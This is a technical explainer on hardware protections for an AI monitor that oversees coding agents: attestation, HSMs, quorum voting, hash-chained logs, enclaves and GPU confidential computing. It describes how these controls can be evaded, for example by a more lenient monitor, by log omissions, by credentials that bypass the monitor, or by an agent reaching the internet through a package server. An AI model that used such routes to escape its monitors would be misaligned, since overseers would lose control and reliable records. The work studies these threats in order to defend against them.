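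OpenTitan addresses a different problem: buyers usually can't inspect the design of the chip they have to trust. Google and its partners have been developing this open-source root of trust for about seven years. In March 2026, Google announced in *OpenTitan shipping in production* that the chip, made by Nuvoton, was shipping in Chromebooks. lowRISC, the organisation that looks after the project, adds in *OpenTitan ships in Chromebooks* that Google expected to deploy the chip in data centres later in the year, and that Caliptra already reuses parts of the design.

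Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, tested OpenTitan chips in its laboratory, assuming a strong attacker. Its *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* reports that the work led to several hardening measures. The institute cooperated with the design teams at Google, lowRISC and Nuvoton, so the evaluation wasn't fully independent, but the changes suggest that outside testing was useful. Even with an open design, users must still trust the factory to produce the chip as published.

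Most of the monitor's computation probably runs on a GPU, which has its own firmware that the server's TPM might not measure. AI chipmakers have therefore added roots of trust to their chips. dotmagazine's *Silicon-Level Sovereignty* (2026) discusses NVIDIA's Hopper architecture, Google's TPU v5p with Titan, and Microsoft's Cerberus. NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper chip, can measure its boot code, firmware and security mode and sign a report of these measurements. The company's verifier should check this report too.

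In NIST's draft SP 800-239, Guo and Tomlinson rank threats to firmware among the most significant that AI data centres face. Malicious firmware runs below the operating system with high privileges, and it can survive both reinstalling the operating system and replacing the disk. They also note that a baseboard management controller can install firmware and change how a server starts. An intruder who takes over this controller may therefore be able to plant code beneath the monitor.

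The draft recommends combining hardware roots of trust with "zero trust", a policy under which every user, device and program must continually prove that it has permission to act. Attestation can show that a server started with approved software, and zero trust limits what the server can reach if someone compromises it anyway. Guo and Tomlinson consider hardware roots of trust effective against attacks on the firmware that starts a server.

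However, the draft gives only general advice. It calls a hardware root of trust "immutable" and gives the TPM as an example, although Google plans for faults in the changeable part of its own root. It also doesn't specify which components should attest, how often, or who should set the expected values. According to the draft, AI data centres still lack established security standards of their own. The public comment period closed on 25 September 2026, so a later version may be more specific.

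### What a matching report leaves open

Attestation covers only what someone chose to measure. Google's examples bind credentials to versions of the kernel and firmware, but the company running the monitor also cares about the monitor's program, the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), its instructions and its policy file. If the company measures the program but not the instructions, the administrator can instruct the monitor to ignore sabotage and the attestation report will still match the expected values.

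A dishonest administrator who controls the verifier can defeat the check by adding the hash of his altered monitor to the approved list. The company therefore needs different people to manage the monitor and the verifier, and preferably more than one person to approve each change to the list. This creates regular work, because every legitimate update changes the measurements. If staff forget to add the new values to the list, the verifier will reject a good monitor.

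A match also doesn't mean the software is sound. The package server at OpenAI could have passed a perfect attestation while running a kernel with a published flaw. Attestation would have helped if OpenAI had removed that kernel from its approved list, as Google does when it retires a faulty version. But attestation can't expose a flaw that nobody has found, or show how well the monitor recognises sabotage.

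A server may run for months after it measures the software it loads. If an intruder takes over the monitor during that time, the register still contains the hash of the original program, and a new challenge will produce a freshly signed report with the old, correct value. Data in memory can change too. Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which attackers corrupted GPU memory and made AI models much less accurate. Restarting the server regularly removes some kinds of intrusion, but an intruder can use the same flaw to get back in.

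Anyone who extracts a chip's signing key can forge its attestation reports, as has happened with some processor enclaves. A genuine report may also come from a machine under an attacker's physical control. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) notes that attestation of a protected virtual machine doesn't show whether its hardware is in a physically trustworthy place, and proposes linking the report to the TPM of a known data-centre machine.

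Finally, the agents' actions can bypass the approved monitor even when it is running correctly. The report describes the monitor's server but doesn't show whether the release system waited for the monitor's decision. The company has to enforce that separately, for example by making the release system reject anything without the monitor's signature.

### Attesting what a program does

Researchers are trying to extend attestation to cover how a program behaves while it runs, as well as what was loaded. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) addresses attacks that make an unmodified program run its instructions in an order its developers never intended. These attacks change neither the program on disk nor the hash taken at loading, so ordinary attestation can't detect them.

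WarpGuard starts with a map of the permitted jumps between parts of a program. It records the jumps the program makes and sends them to a verifier, which checks for any not on the map. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and recording each one separately would be too slow. But NVIDIA GPUs run threads in groups of 32 that usually execute the same instruction together, so WarpGuard makes one record for the group and separate records when the threads diverge.

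The design also covers the handover from the CPU to the GPU. An attacker might leave every GPU program intact but launch the wrong one. In the paper's example, an attacker replaces a robot's obstacle detector with another legitimate model that usually reports no obstacle. An intruder could similarly replace the company's monitor with an approved but more lenient model. WarpGuard's policies list which GPU programs the CPU may launch from each point in its own code.

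Lindenmeier and colleagues reproduced one published attack on a small NVIDIA computer designed for robots and similar devices, and their verifier detected the illegal jump. They tested only this attack, but argue from the design that WarpGuard would catch several others. The prototype collects records from the CPU without checking them, and a person has to compare the GPU launches with the policy.

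On eight models for tasks such as image recognition, the version that records only the start of each function made processing 1.9 to 6.9 times slower, and the more detailed version made it 15.5 to 120 times slower. Most of the delay comes from the software tools that insert the recording code. Hardware tracing can reduce the slowdown on CPUs to below 5%, but the authors know of no publicly available equivalent for NVIDIA GPUs.

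WarpGuard would also give the company limited protection against the intruders considered so far. It assumes that the operating system and GPU drivers are trustworthy, but a capable agent may take them over. An attacker who controls a GPU program might erase the evidence before the CPU collects it. And if hidden instructions in a file cause the monitor to approve sabotage, the monitor's program may make only permitted jumps and still reach the wrong answer.

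### Attesting which model gave an answer

PAL\*M, a system that Chantasantitam and colleagues built, attests to properties of AI models and data. It can provide evidence that a model came from a particular training run, achieved a certain test score, or gave a particular answer to a question. It runs inside a protected virtual machine connected to an H100 GPU. To attest to an answer, PAL\*M hashes the question, the model, the component that converts text into numbers, and the reply. The processor then signs these hashes together with measurements of the protected machine and the GPU's own report.

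Training data requires another method. Training programs usually read records in random order, and the TPM's rule would give a different result for every order. PAL\*M instead hashes each record d together with its position in the dataset and multiplies the results, using arithmetic modulo a large prime number q:

dataset hash = h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(dₙ ‖ n) mod q

Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so reading the records in random order doesn't affect the result. But the product changes if an attacker alters a record or substitutes one for another.

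The table compares running times with and without these measurements. Both columns include the time added by the protected virtual machine. In the first three rows, the program reads its data from disk as needed.

| Task | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2, a small language model | 401.2 minutes | 425.0 minutes | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B | 361.8 minutes | 369.6 minutes | 2.1% |
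| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on a general-knowledge test | 7.80 minutes | 8.78 minutes | 12.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B answering 50 questions in one session | 227.0 seconds | 256.2 seconds | 12.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B answering one question | 14.5 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 198% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues summarise the overhead as less than 11% for common operations. Most of their percentages give the extra time as a share of the total including that extra time, so they are lower than the increases in the table. The increase is so large for a single question because PAL\*M spends about 27 seconds on measurement, apparently mostly on hashing the model. For 50 questions it spends about 28 seconds. The overhead would therefore be much less of a problem for a monitor that reviews long sessions than for one that needs a new proof for every small action.

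The team also used an automated tool to verify the attestation protocol. That analysis assumes that the processor and GPU work correctly and excludes physical attacks and leaks through timing or similar side effects.

This kind of attestation would let the company confirm that its approved model, rather than a more lenient one, produced the verdict on a particular session. It is stronger evidence than a record of what the server loaded months earlier, although the verdict could still be wrong.

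## Keys, approvals and logs held in separate devices

Attestation can show that a server started with approved software, but an intruder who later takes over the server can copy any secret in its memory. The company's most valuable secret is the key that signs its releases, because customers' machines would accept malicious software signed with a stolen copy.

A hardware security module (HSM), the usual protection for cryptographic keys, is a tamper-resistant device that uses the keys without releasing them. Similar devices can confirm approvals and protect logs.

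### How an HSM signs a release

An HSM is a small computer with its own processor, memory and source of random numbers. It may be a card inside a server or a separate box on the network. At the start it generates a pair of keys and, like Google's Titan chip, gives out only the public one, which the company sends to its customers. Each release then takes three steps:

1. The release server computes the hash of the new software and sends it to the HSM with the server's credentials.
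2. The HSM checks that this caller may use this key for signing.
3. The HSM computes the signature internally and returns only the signature.

There is no known practical way to derive the private key from properly generated signatures, so an intruder who copies the release server's entire memory and disk still doesn't have the key.

HSMs break down, so the company also needs a backup of the key. A well-designed device exports the key only in an encrypted form that another approved HSM can open. If staff export the key in a readable form for convenience, the HSM no longer protects it.

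FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic devices and software, defines four levels of security.

| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Approved algorithms and ordinary production-quality equipment, with no special physical protection |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show signs of tampering, and operators who log in by role |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, erasure of keys if someone opens it, individual logins, and protected channels for moving keys in and out |
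| 4 | Detection of physical attack from any direction, erasure of keys in response, protection against abnormal voltage and temperature, and logins with more than one factor |

A dishonest administrator can open the server's case, which is a reason to choose Level 3 or above. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft on protecting AI models from the most capable state attackers, sets Level 3 as the minimum for devices that encrypt traffic between sites.

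Security certification doesn't guarantee that a device is free of flaws. In 2017 researchers announced that a widely used Infineon software library in certified security chips generated weak RSA keys. An attacker could calculate some private keys from the public keys alone. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on hundreds of thousands of identity cards. Owners of such devices need a way to replace keys quickly, even keys that have never left the hardware.

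### Showing that someone was present

A personal security key does a similar job for one employee. It is a small device, often on a keyring, that plugs into a laptop or connects to it wirelessly. When the employee logs in, the website sends a random challenge, and the browser adds the site's address. Once the employee touches the device's sensor, it signs both with a private key that it holds only for that site. If a fake site forwards the signed reply to the real one, the real site rejects it because it contains the fake site's address.

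The key's touch sensor connects directly to the key's own chip, so software on the laptop can't simulate a touch. An intruder or AI agent controlling the laptop remotely therefore needs someone to touch the key. A touch shows that somebody was present, but not who. Some keys also require a PIN or a fingerprint, which makes a stolen key less useful.

Most security keys have no screen, so the employee can't see which request a touch will approve. If malicious software on the laptop sends its own request just as the employee expects to log in, the employee may approve that request by mistake. The software can also wait until the employee has logged in and then act through the open session.

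### What laboratories say about their own approvals

Anthropic described its use of both measures in a May 2025 report on the protections it calls AI Safety Level 3. An employee who needs access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic also requires changes to its security infrastructure code to be signed.

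Anthropic says it aims to make the compromise of any one account less likely to expose the weights. It excluded sophisticated insiders and state attackers from the threats these protections had to meet, and listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks. When it announced the third version of its safety policy in 2026, Anthropic said it had continued working to improve the protections. These are the company's own descriptions, and they don't show how often the second person refuses a request.

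OpenAI has published less about approvals inside the company. Its post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that it has reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that stay active when nobody is using them. The post doesn't mention hardware keys or two-person approval, though OpenAI may use them. OpenAI required customers in its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to switch to passkeys or security keys by 1 June 2026, according to the technology website Doolpa (2026).

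Thiergart and colleagues go further, calling for two-person authorisation of critical operations on the most sensitive models, with at least one of the two from the most heavily vetted group of staff. Two such people would also have to be present whenever anyone worked in the protected rooms. The draft incorporates an existing US government control. The control's text warns that two people may collude and that waiting for a second person can be dangerous in an emergency. It suggests rotating the duty to address the risk of collusion.

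### Five votes to loosen, three to tighten

*Guillotine*, the proposed hypervisor for dangerous AI models, deals with emergencies by making a model's isolation easier to tighten than to loosen. Seven administrators control how strictly the system isolates a model. At least five must agree, through a hardware security module (HSM), to loosen the isolation, but only three to tighten it. The software that supervises the model can tighten the isolation without a vote but can never loosen it.

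An HSM can enforce a rule like this by checking that it has received valid signatures from five different administrators on the same command. Another method is to divide a key into shares. In Adi Shamir's scheme from 1979, the secret is the height at which a random curve crosses the vertical axis, and each administrator receives one other point on the curve. If the curve is a polynomial of degree four, any five points determine it, while four give no information about the secret. But the shares have to be combined somewhere to rebuild the key, and wherever that happens needs protection too.

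Suppose an attacker has compromised each administrator independently with probability 0.1. This figure is only an illustration. There are 21 ways to choose five administrators from seven, seven ways to choose six, and one way to choose all of them, so:

P(5 or more) = 21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.00018

The same method gives about 0.026 for three or more. Corrupt administrators can also do harm by refusing to vote, so each threshold affects both how many of them it takes to force an approval and how many it takes to block one.

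| What the corrupt administrators want | Number needed | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Loosen the isolation | 5 | 0.00018 |
| Prevent the others from tightening it | 5 | 0.00018 |
| Tighten it for no good reason | 3 | 0.026 |
| Prevent the others from loosening it | 3 | 0.026 |

Each of the two dangerous outcomes requires five corrupt administrators. Three can interrupt useful work, which is harmful but usually easier to repair. Under an ordinary two-person rule, in which any two of the seven may approve, the attacker would need only two, and the probability would be about 0.15.

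Honest administrators also have to be available. If each has a 50% chance of answering a call at night, at least three will answer about 77% of the time. That may be too low for an emergency, so the company would need a duty rota or an automatic default. OpenAI has such a default for its most serious monitoring alerts. It expects staff to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

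The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that the administrators are independent. *Guillotine*'s voting rule is meant to work even if a model has manipulated some of them. But all seven may read the same test results, use the same brand of security key and answer to the same manager. A model that can falsify the test results doesn't need to corrupt five people separately, because honest administrators will vote for the wrong action.

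Suppose there is a 1% chance of a deception that convinces everyone. The probability of a wrongful loosening then rises from 0.00018 to about 0.0102, nearly 58 times as high. Adding more administrators hardly helps, since the shared deception accounts for almost all the risk. Giving some of them evidence from a separate source, such as network records that the model and its host can't alter, would help more.

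### Logs that reveal tampering

The company also needs to know later what its agents did and who approved it. A hash chain makes an ordinary log harder to alter. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorising agents' actions from a separate machine, each row of the log contains a sequence number n and a hash that, like the value in a TPM's register, also depends on everything before it:

hashₙ = SHA-256(hashₙ₋₁ ‖ n ‖ contentsₙ)

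If an administrator changes row 60 of the log, its hash no longer matches its contents. If he corrects that hash, row 61 no longer matches row 60. A checking program recomputes the chain from the start and reports the first break, including any gap in the numbering. The hashes cover digests of sensitive material, so the operator can erase the material to comply with privacy rules without breaking the chain.

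An administrator who controls the entire log can change row 60 and recompute every later hash, which produces a valid chain. To detect this, an auditor needs a copy of a later hash stored somewhere the administrator can't reach. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* makes the general point that an append-only log under the operator's own control may reveal tampering, but the auditor still has to trust the operator.

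Three additions make it harder to rewrite the log this way. A separate device can sign the latest hash after every entry. Each signature can include a counter that only goes up, even after a restart. The company can also send each entry to write-once storage, which prevents anyone from changing or deleting it until a set date.

| Alteration | Hash chain alone | With a device's signatures | With signatures that include a counter | With a write-once copy |
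|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change or remove one old entry | Revealed | Revealed | Revealed | Revealed |
| Change an entry and recompute the chain | Hidden | Revealed, unless the intruder can get new signatures | Revealed | Revealed |
| Remove the newest entries | Hidden | Hidden | Revealed, if the auditor asks the device for its current count | Revealed |
| Never send an event to the log | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

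The counter helps because the device can't repeat a number. Suppose it has signed 100 entries and an intruder rewrites the last 41. If he can still use the device, he can get the rewritten entries signed, but their numbers will start at 101, and an auditor will see that 60 to 100 are missing. In a cloud service, the provider's software usually enforces write-once storage, so the auditor relies on the provider as well.

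Most of these methods are decades old. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for sealing records of agents' work, traces them to Haber and Stornetta, who linked hashes to timestamp documents. Schneier and Kelsey later protected entries on the vulnerable machine. After each entry, their method derives a new key from the current one, then erases the old key. An intruder can't recover the erased keys, so he can't convincingly alter entries logged before the break-in. Crosby and Wallach arranged hashes in a tree, which makes large logs quicker to check. In a log of a million entries, about 20 hashes are enough to prove that one entry is present.

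### Events that never reach the log

The last row of the table is the most serious limit. Zhao (2026) proves it in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. Suppose an agent's log contains two emails, both with a person's approval. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. The entries, signatures and outside copies of the hashes are identical in both cases, so no method of checking them can establish that every email the agent sent had approval.

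In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) used aider, a coding agent, to demonstrate the problem. They modified its harness, the software that runs the agent and writes its log, so that the log omitted a reply from the language model in 14 runs and included an invented sentence in another 14. The harness's hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs. A second log, kept outside the harness, exposed every change.

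The same thing happens without sabotage. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts only one tool request at a time. When a model sent several, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found replies missing from the records of 19 of 28 ordinary runs with one model, either for this reason or for one other.

Their second log records messages to and from the language model, along with processes and file changes on the machine, none of which the harness can avoid. In a test with rules fixed in advance, comparing the two logs revealed 64 of 66 alterations and produced no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. With the agent's log alone, the best language model identified 49% of altered records in an earlier set, and a panel of human readers identified 37%.

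The comparison can miss added entries. Dai and colleagues gave a language model the rules and asked it to add entries that would escape notice. It succeeded in all 35 attempts that repeated a genuine sentence and failed in all 65 that used new text. After a small change, a stricter version of the check stopped all 50 attempts in the next round. The second log recorded at most a success or failure code for a run's final command, so a harness could misreport the rest of that command's output. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, and the experiment assumed an honest operator.

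Dai and colleagues found missing entries using ordinary software, so the company doesn't need a special chip to do this. It needs a second record, written by something the agent doesn't control, at a point every relevant action must pass. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found no record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. The HSM can supply such a record for releases. If its counter shows 41 signatures and the release log lists 40, an entry is missing from the log.

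### Signing what the device cannot judge

An agent that has taken over the release server can still get the HSM to sign a sabotaged release, because the server's credentials are valid. Customers then receive the sabotaged release with a genuine signature. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) write in *AI Identity* that a credential can verify what an agent is but can't guarantee what it will do.

Requiring several approvers doesn't fully solve this. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, even though several people had to authorise transfers from the wallet involved. The thieves didn't need to steal the approvers' keys, because they had altered the web interface to display a routine transfer while the approvers signed a different transaction. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

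One remedy is a trusted display, a screen that the signing device controls directly. If the laptop shows a payment of $100 but submits one of $1 million, the device's screen shows $1 million. This works well when the approver can judge a request from a few readable facts and checks them. It works less well for a software release, which may contain thousands of changed lines. The screen can show the release's version number and hash, but the approver can't tell from them whether the code has been sabotaged.

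The approver can at least approve that hash, so nobody can substitute another release afterwards. Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm whose agent sends email. The firm's policy requires a person to approve each attachment and recipient in advance, and a separate server records the approval. For one email, the recipient and attachment hash in that record match those at the mail gateway. For another, sent to a press address, the only confirmation is in the agent's chat window, so that email violates the policy. Even the first email's record doesn't show what the approver understood. Zhao also warns that asking people to approve each action may encourage them to rely too heavily on the machine, and suggests approving a precisely defined batch instead.

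Rate limits reduce the damage when harm grows with the number of signatures. An HSM that issues at most ten administrator credentials a day prevents an intruder from creating thousands before anyone notices. A limit on signing releases is much less effective, because one sabotaged release can reach every customer. An intruder could also use up the day's allowance to delay an urgent security fix.

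Fixed signing rules are more promising for the company. The HSM, or a small protected program in front of it, could block signing unless two independent build machines produced the same hash from the reviewed source code, two employees approved that hash, and the monitor signed it. An agent that controlled only the release server could no longer get a signature for its altered version.

The rules can check only what a simple program can decide, and they still rely on the monitor's verdict being right. Chu (2026) points out in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that a combination of permitted actions can also cause harm. One release might add a harmless-looking update mechanism and a later one might use it to install malicious code, even though each release passes every rule. Thiergart and colleagues report that current AI chips have no mechanism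 to prevent attackers from stealing data through such combinations.

More detailed rules would catch more cases, but they would also enlarge the trusted computing base, and someone must be able to change them when the software changes. As with the verifier's list of approved software, no administrator should be able to change the rules alone, so the company should require a quorum to loosen them, much as *Guillotine* does for isolation. The company also has to protect the monitor, because an intruder who alters it or uses its key can give the HSM the approval it requires.

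## Running a monitor inside a processor enclave

The monitor is a language model and needs far more memory and computing power than the HSM has, so the company can't protect it by moving it there. An enclave gives weaker protection against physical attack, but on a suitable server it can run ordinary programs at close to normal speed.

### What the processor protects and what the host keeps

As Sakurai explains in *TEE Anchor* (2026), many enclave designs encrypt the protected memory as well as blocking the host's operating system and hypervisor from accessing it. The processor also attests to the software the enclave started with, much as a TPM does for a server.

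Intel's SGX protects selected parts of an application, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, known as a confidential virtual machine. Forough and colleagues consider confidential virtual machines better suited to protecting an existing service, but these machines have a larger trusted computing base. A language-model monitor, with its drivers and libraries, would probably need a confidential virtual machine. A flaw in the operating system inside that machine could expose the monitor's key, even though the host can't read it.

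The host still runs the machine, which leaves an intruder who controls it with several options.

| What the intruder tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Read the monitor's memory or change its code | The processor denies access |
| Start an altered monitor | The attestation report doesn't match, so the verifier withholds the key |
| Stop the monitor or give it no processor time | Succeeds |
| Block or delay its messages | Succeeds, although encryption and signatures reveal any changes to them |
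| Give it a false account of what an agent did | Succeeds if the monitor has no other source |
| Replace a file it saved with an older copy | Succeeds unless the monitor can check the file's age |

The risk that an intruder will restore old data is easy to overlook. Suppose the monitor keeps an encrypted list of agents it has suspended. The intruder can't edit the list, but he can replace it with yesterday's copy, which is genuine but omits today's suspensions. A counter in a separate device would reveal the substitution, as it does for logs.

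*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) describes how Arm divides this work in its Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), a newer design for confidential virtual machines. The hypervisor, with roughly 300,000 lines of code, still schedules the processor and allocates memory. A firmware component of about 27,000 lines checks what the hypervisor does to protected machines. Users have to trust the firmware, but the hypervisor is outside the trusted computing base for secrecy and integrity. They still have to trust the hypervisor to keep the monitor running.

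### A monitored action, step by step

Suppose an agent tries to change a record in a company's customer database. A gateway on a separate machine holds the database password, and the monitor runs in an enclave.

1. The agent sends its request to the gateway.
2. The gateway chooses a new random number and sends it to the monitor with the full request and any evidence the monitor needs.
3. The monitor decides whether to allow the request and signs its verdict with a key that it received only after passing attestation.
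4. The gateway checks the verdict. If it is valid and favourable, the gateway carries out the request.

The signature covers three things:

verdict = Sign(H(request) ‖ random number ‖ decision)

The hash ties the verdict to one exact request, and the random number, like an attestation challenge, prevents the agent from reusing an old approval. If no valid verdict arrives within a set time, the gateway refuses the request. An intruder who shuts down the monitor can therefore interrupt the agents' work but can't approve anything.

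If the agent finds the database password in an old configuration file, it can log in directly and make any change without going through the monitor. The monitor's attestation report will still match and all its verdicts will still be genuine, but none of them will cover the harmful request. OpenAI's agents found this kind of unintended route in 2026 when they reached the internet through the package server.

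An enclave can't close these routes, because it doesn't control the rest of the network. The company has to change the password, give the new one only to the gateway, and make the database reject connections from other machines. It has to do the same for every other system an agent could damage. Forough and colleagues find that external tools and storage often remain outside the protected boundary, and that no established framework yet covers an agent from end to end.

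The gateway also needs protection, because if it runs on the compromised host, the intruder can make it ignore the monitor's verdicts. The company can keep the gateway on a separate machine, or put the password inside the enclave so that only the monitor's program can send requests to the database. The second option removes the need for a gateway but adds code to the enclave. Alternatively, the target can verify the monitor's signature itself, as the HSM does before it signs a release.

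### Proving that a guardrail ran

People who use an agent over the internet usually have only the developer's word that it has a guardrail, a program that checks the agent's inputs, actions or answers. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system, described in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, that gives users evidence of the guardrail without revealing the developer's private instructions.

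The developer places a published guardrail inside a wrapper program, and the enclave measures the wrapper when it starts. The private agent then loads as secret data and can reach a language model only through a local server in the enclave, which applies the guardrail to the agent's inputs, tool requests and outputs. When a user wants proof of an answer, the enclave signs the wrapper's measurement together with a hash of the question and answer. The user can compute the expected measurement from the published code, compare it with the signed one, and check that the hash matches the conversation.

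Jin and colleagues tested the verification by altering the guardrail's code 10 times, the signed report 100 times and the answer 100 times, and it caught every change. The verification was designed to catch these alterations, so the result shows only that they implemented it correctly.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent, ran on Amazon's cloud with two guardrails. Llama Guard 3 looks for unsafe content, and Loki checks facts through web searches.

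| Step | Without the enclave | With the enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 seconds | 0.55 seconds | 29.7% |
| Agent's answer in the same test | 2.05 seconds | 2.83 seconds | 38.0% |
| Loki check | 15.96 seconds | 20.41 seconds | 27.8% |
| Agent's answer in the same test | 1.93 seconds | 2.41 seconds | 24.8% |

Jin and colleagues give the average increase as 34%, although these four figures average about 30%. Times varied widely between requests, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Producing the signed report took another 0.1 seconds, and checking it took about 0.005 seconds.

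The enclave's server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary server that could run the agent. Most of the difference comes from the larger machine, which is needed because the enclave must hold its entire software environment in memory. Still, the server costs about $1,700 a year, a minor expense for a company that runs many coding agents.

According to the paper, its proof "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety". In the paper's tests, Llama Guard 3 recognised only 54% of unsafe content. The guardrail's code also has to be public, so a malicious developer can test different wordings on a copy until one gets past the guardrail. The developer could then present a valid proof alongside misleading financial advice.

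The enclave doesn't measure the agent, which loads after the wrapper, so an agent that can run commands inside the enclave might bypass the guardrail without changing the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the developer's contribution to instructions that can't execute as code. Coding agents have to run commands, so the company should keep them out of the monitor's enclave.

The proof also depends on Amazon and on whoever runs the language models. Amazon's hypervisor measures the code and protects the signing keys, which can keep out an administrator at the company using the enclave, but not a dishonest cloud provider. Both the agent's model and Llama Guard 3 ran on external services, so the proof shows that the approved program requested a judgement, but not which model supplied it.

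The chat version has a further weakness. When the agent itself offers a proof, the signed data includes the answer but not the question, so a user shown a signed "yes" can't tell from the proof what the agent was agreeing to.

### Protecting the language model as well

The company could avoid relying on an external model service by running the monitor's model inside the protected boundary. Some methods compute on encrypted data without an enclave, but they are much slower than enclaves. Forough and colleagues put the overhead of these methods at two to four orders of magnitude, which is impractical for large interactive models.

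AgenTEE puts an agent's program, its language model and the applications it uses in separate confidential virtual machines. The owner of each part checks the attestation report for its machine before sending that machine any secrets. The machines then communicate through shared memory that the host can't read.

Abdollahi and colleagues tested a chatbot and a travel planner with two small language models. They compared AgenTEE with ordinary processes and ordinary virtual machines, and reported median times over nine queries.

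| Agent and model | Ordinary processes | Ordinary virtual machines | AgenTEE | Increase over processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, GPT-2 Medium | 93.5 seconds | 96.3 seconds | 98.3 seconds | 5.1% |
| Chatbot, Llama-3.2-1B | 277.8 seconds | 284.9 seconds | 289.6 seconds | 4.2% |
| Travel planner, GPT-2 Medium | 163.8 seconds | 169.0 seconds | 170.8 seconds | 4.2% |
| Travel planner, Llama-3.2-1B | 462.3 seconds | 473.3 seconds | 485.2 seconds | 4.9% |

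The paper reports this as an overhead below 5.15%. It prints 4.08% for the last row, but the times it lists work out to 4.9%, which is still below 5.15%. About half or more of the increase comes from using virtual machines, and the protection itself adds only 1% to 2.5%.

These results provide little evidence about a full-sized monitor. No commercial hardware with Arm's CCA existed, so the team used a prototype on a small, inexpensive circuit board with no GPU support. Each query took between one and a half and eight minutes. Any fixed delay from passing messages looks small compared with that time, but it could be a larger share on faster hardware.

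Separating the monitor from the agent may be more useful to the company than the exact percentage. The company could run them in different confidential virtual machines, so that an agent that took over its own machine would not automatically reach the monitor.

A monitor based on a large model needs GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports tests on a server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs and an Intel processor that supports TDX. Each job ran with the protection on and off, on the same hardware and data.

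| Workload | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| 229-billion-parameter model writing long answers on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| 72-billion-parameter model on one GPU, with patched software | Usually about 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU, with unpatched software | 34–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The GPUs' calculations were hardly any slower. Most of the loss came from communication, which the protected system encrypts. Each command from the processor to a GPU took about 12 microseconds longer, and one common program sent about 185 commands for every step of text generation:

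185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

In a test with a 9-billion-parameter model, the measured delay was almost the same, with each step rising from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds. Software can avoid most of this delay by bundling the commands, which cut the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04 in a simplified test. The very high losses in the table had a related cause: the unpatched software left the GPU idle while it waited for encrypted results.

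Traffic between GPUs is harder to speed up. Encryption reduced the bandwidth of these links by roughly 10% to 18%, so the slowdown depends on how much data the GPUs need to exchange. Engineers can reduce the slowdown by using fewer GPUs or dividing the model among them differently.

The 1% to 3% loss may not apply to the company's monitor. Asad and Grunseid measured it on workloads that produce long outputs, but a monitor often reads a long session and returns a short verdict. With an input of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), the loss was 14.4% when the model wrote 256 tokens and between 1% and 4% when it wrote 2,048.

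Two further tests used an input of about 32,000 tokens and an output of 256, which is closer to a monitor's work. One model lost 14.5%, while another lost only 1.9% because its GPUs divided the work in a way that required less communication. These tests used settings meant to isolate the causes of the loss, so the company would need to measure its own system. A monitor that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict should lose less.

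Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and they assume the hardware is secure. They didn't measure start-up or attestation time. They note that the protected mode turns off detailed timing and profiling tools because these could leak information. This will make it harder for engineers to diagnose a slow or faulty monitor.

### Why a GPU's protection depends on the processor

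*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes how NVIDIA's Hopper generation extended the protected boundary from the processor to the GPU. But the GPU is not a complete enclave by itself. NVIDIA's release notes describe attaching it to a confidential virtual machine on an Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP processor. The virtual machine prepares the monitor's data, encrypts it for the GPU and decrypts the results.

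Anyone who can read the virtual machine's memory can read the data before encryption, however well the GPU protects its own copy. Attestation also depends on the processor. The verifier receives one report from the processor and another from the GPU, and relies on the processor's report to know that the approved software is controlling the GPU. An attacker who can forge the processor's report could combine it with a genuine GPU report and run the monitor with no protection.

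Outsiders can't easily check how well this works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) describe NVIDIA's system in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* as proprietary, highly complex and hard to inspect, although customers can turn it on without changing their applications. The company would be relying on a large mechanism that few independent researchers have been able to study in detail.

### The physical attacks of 2025

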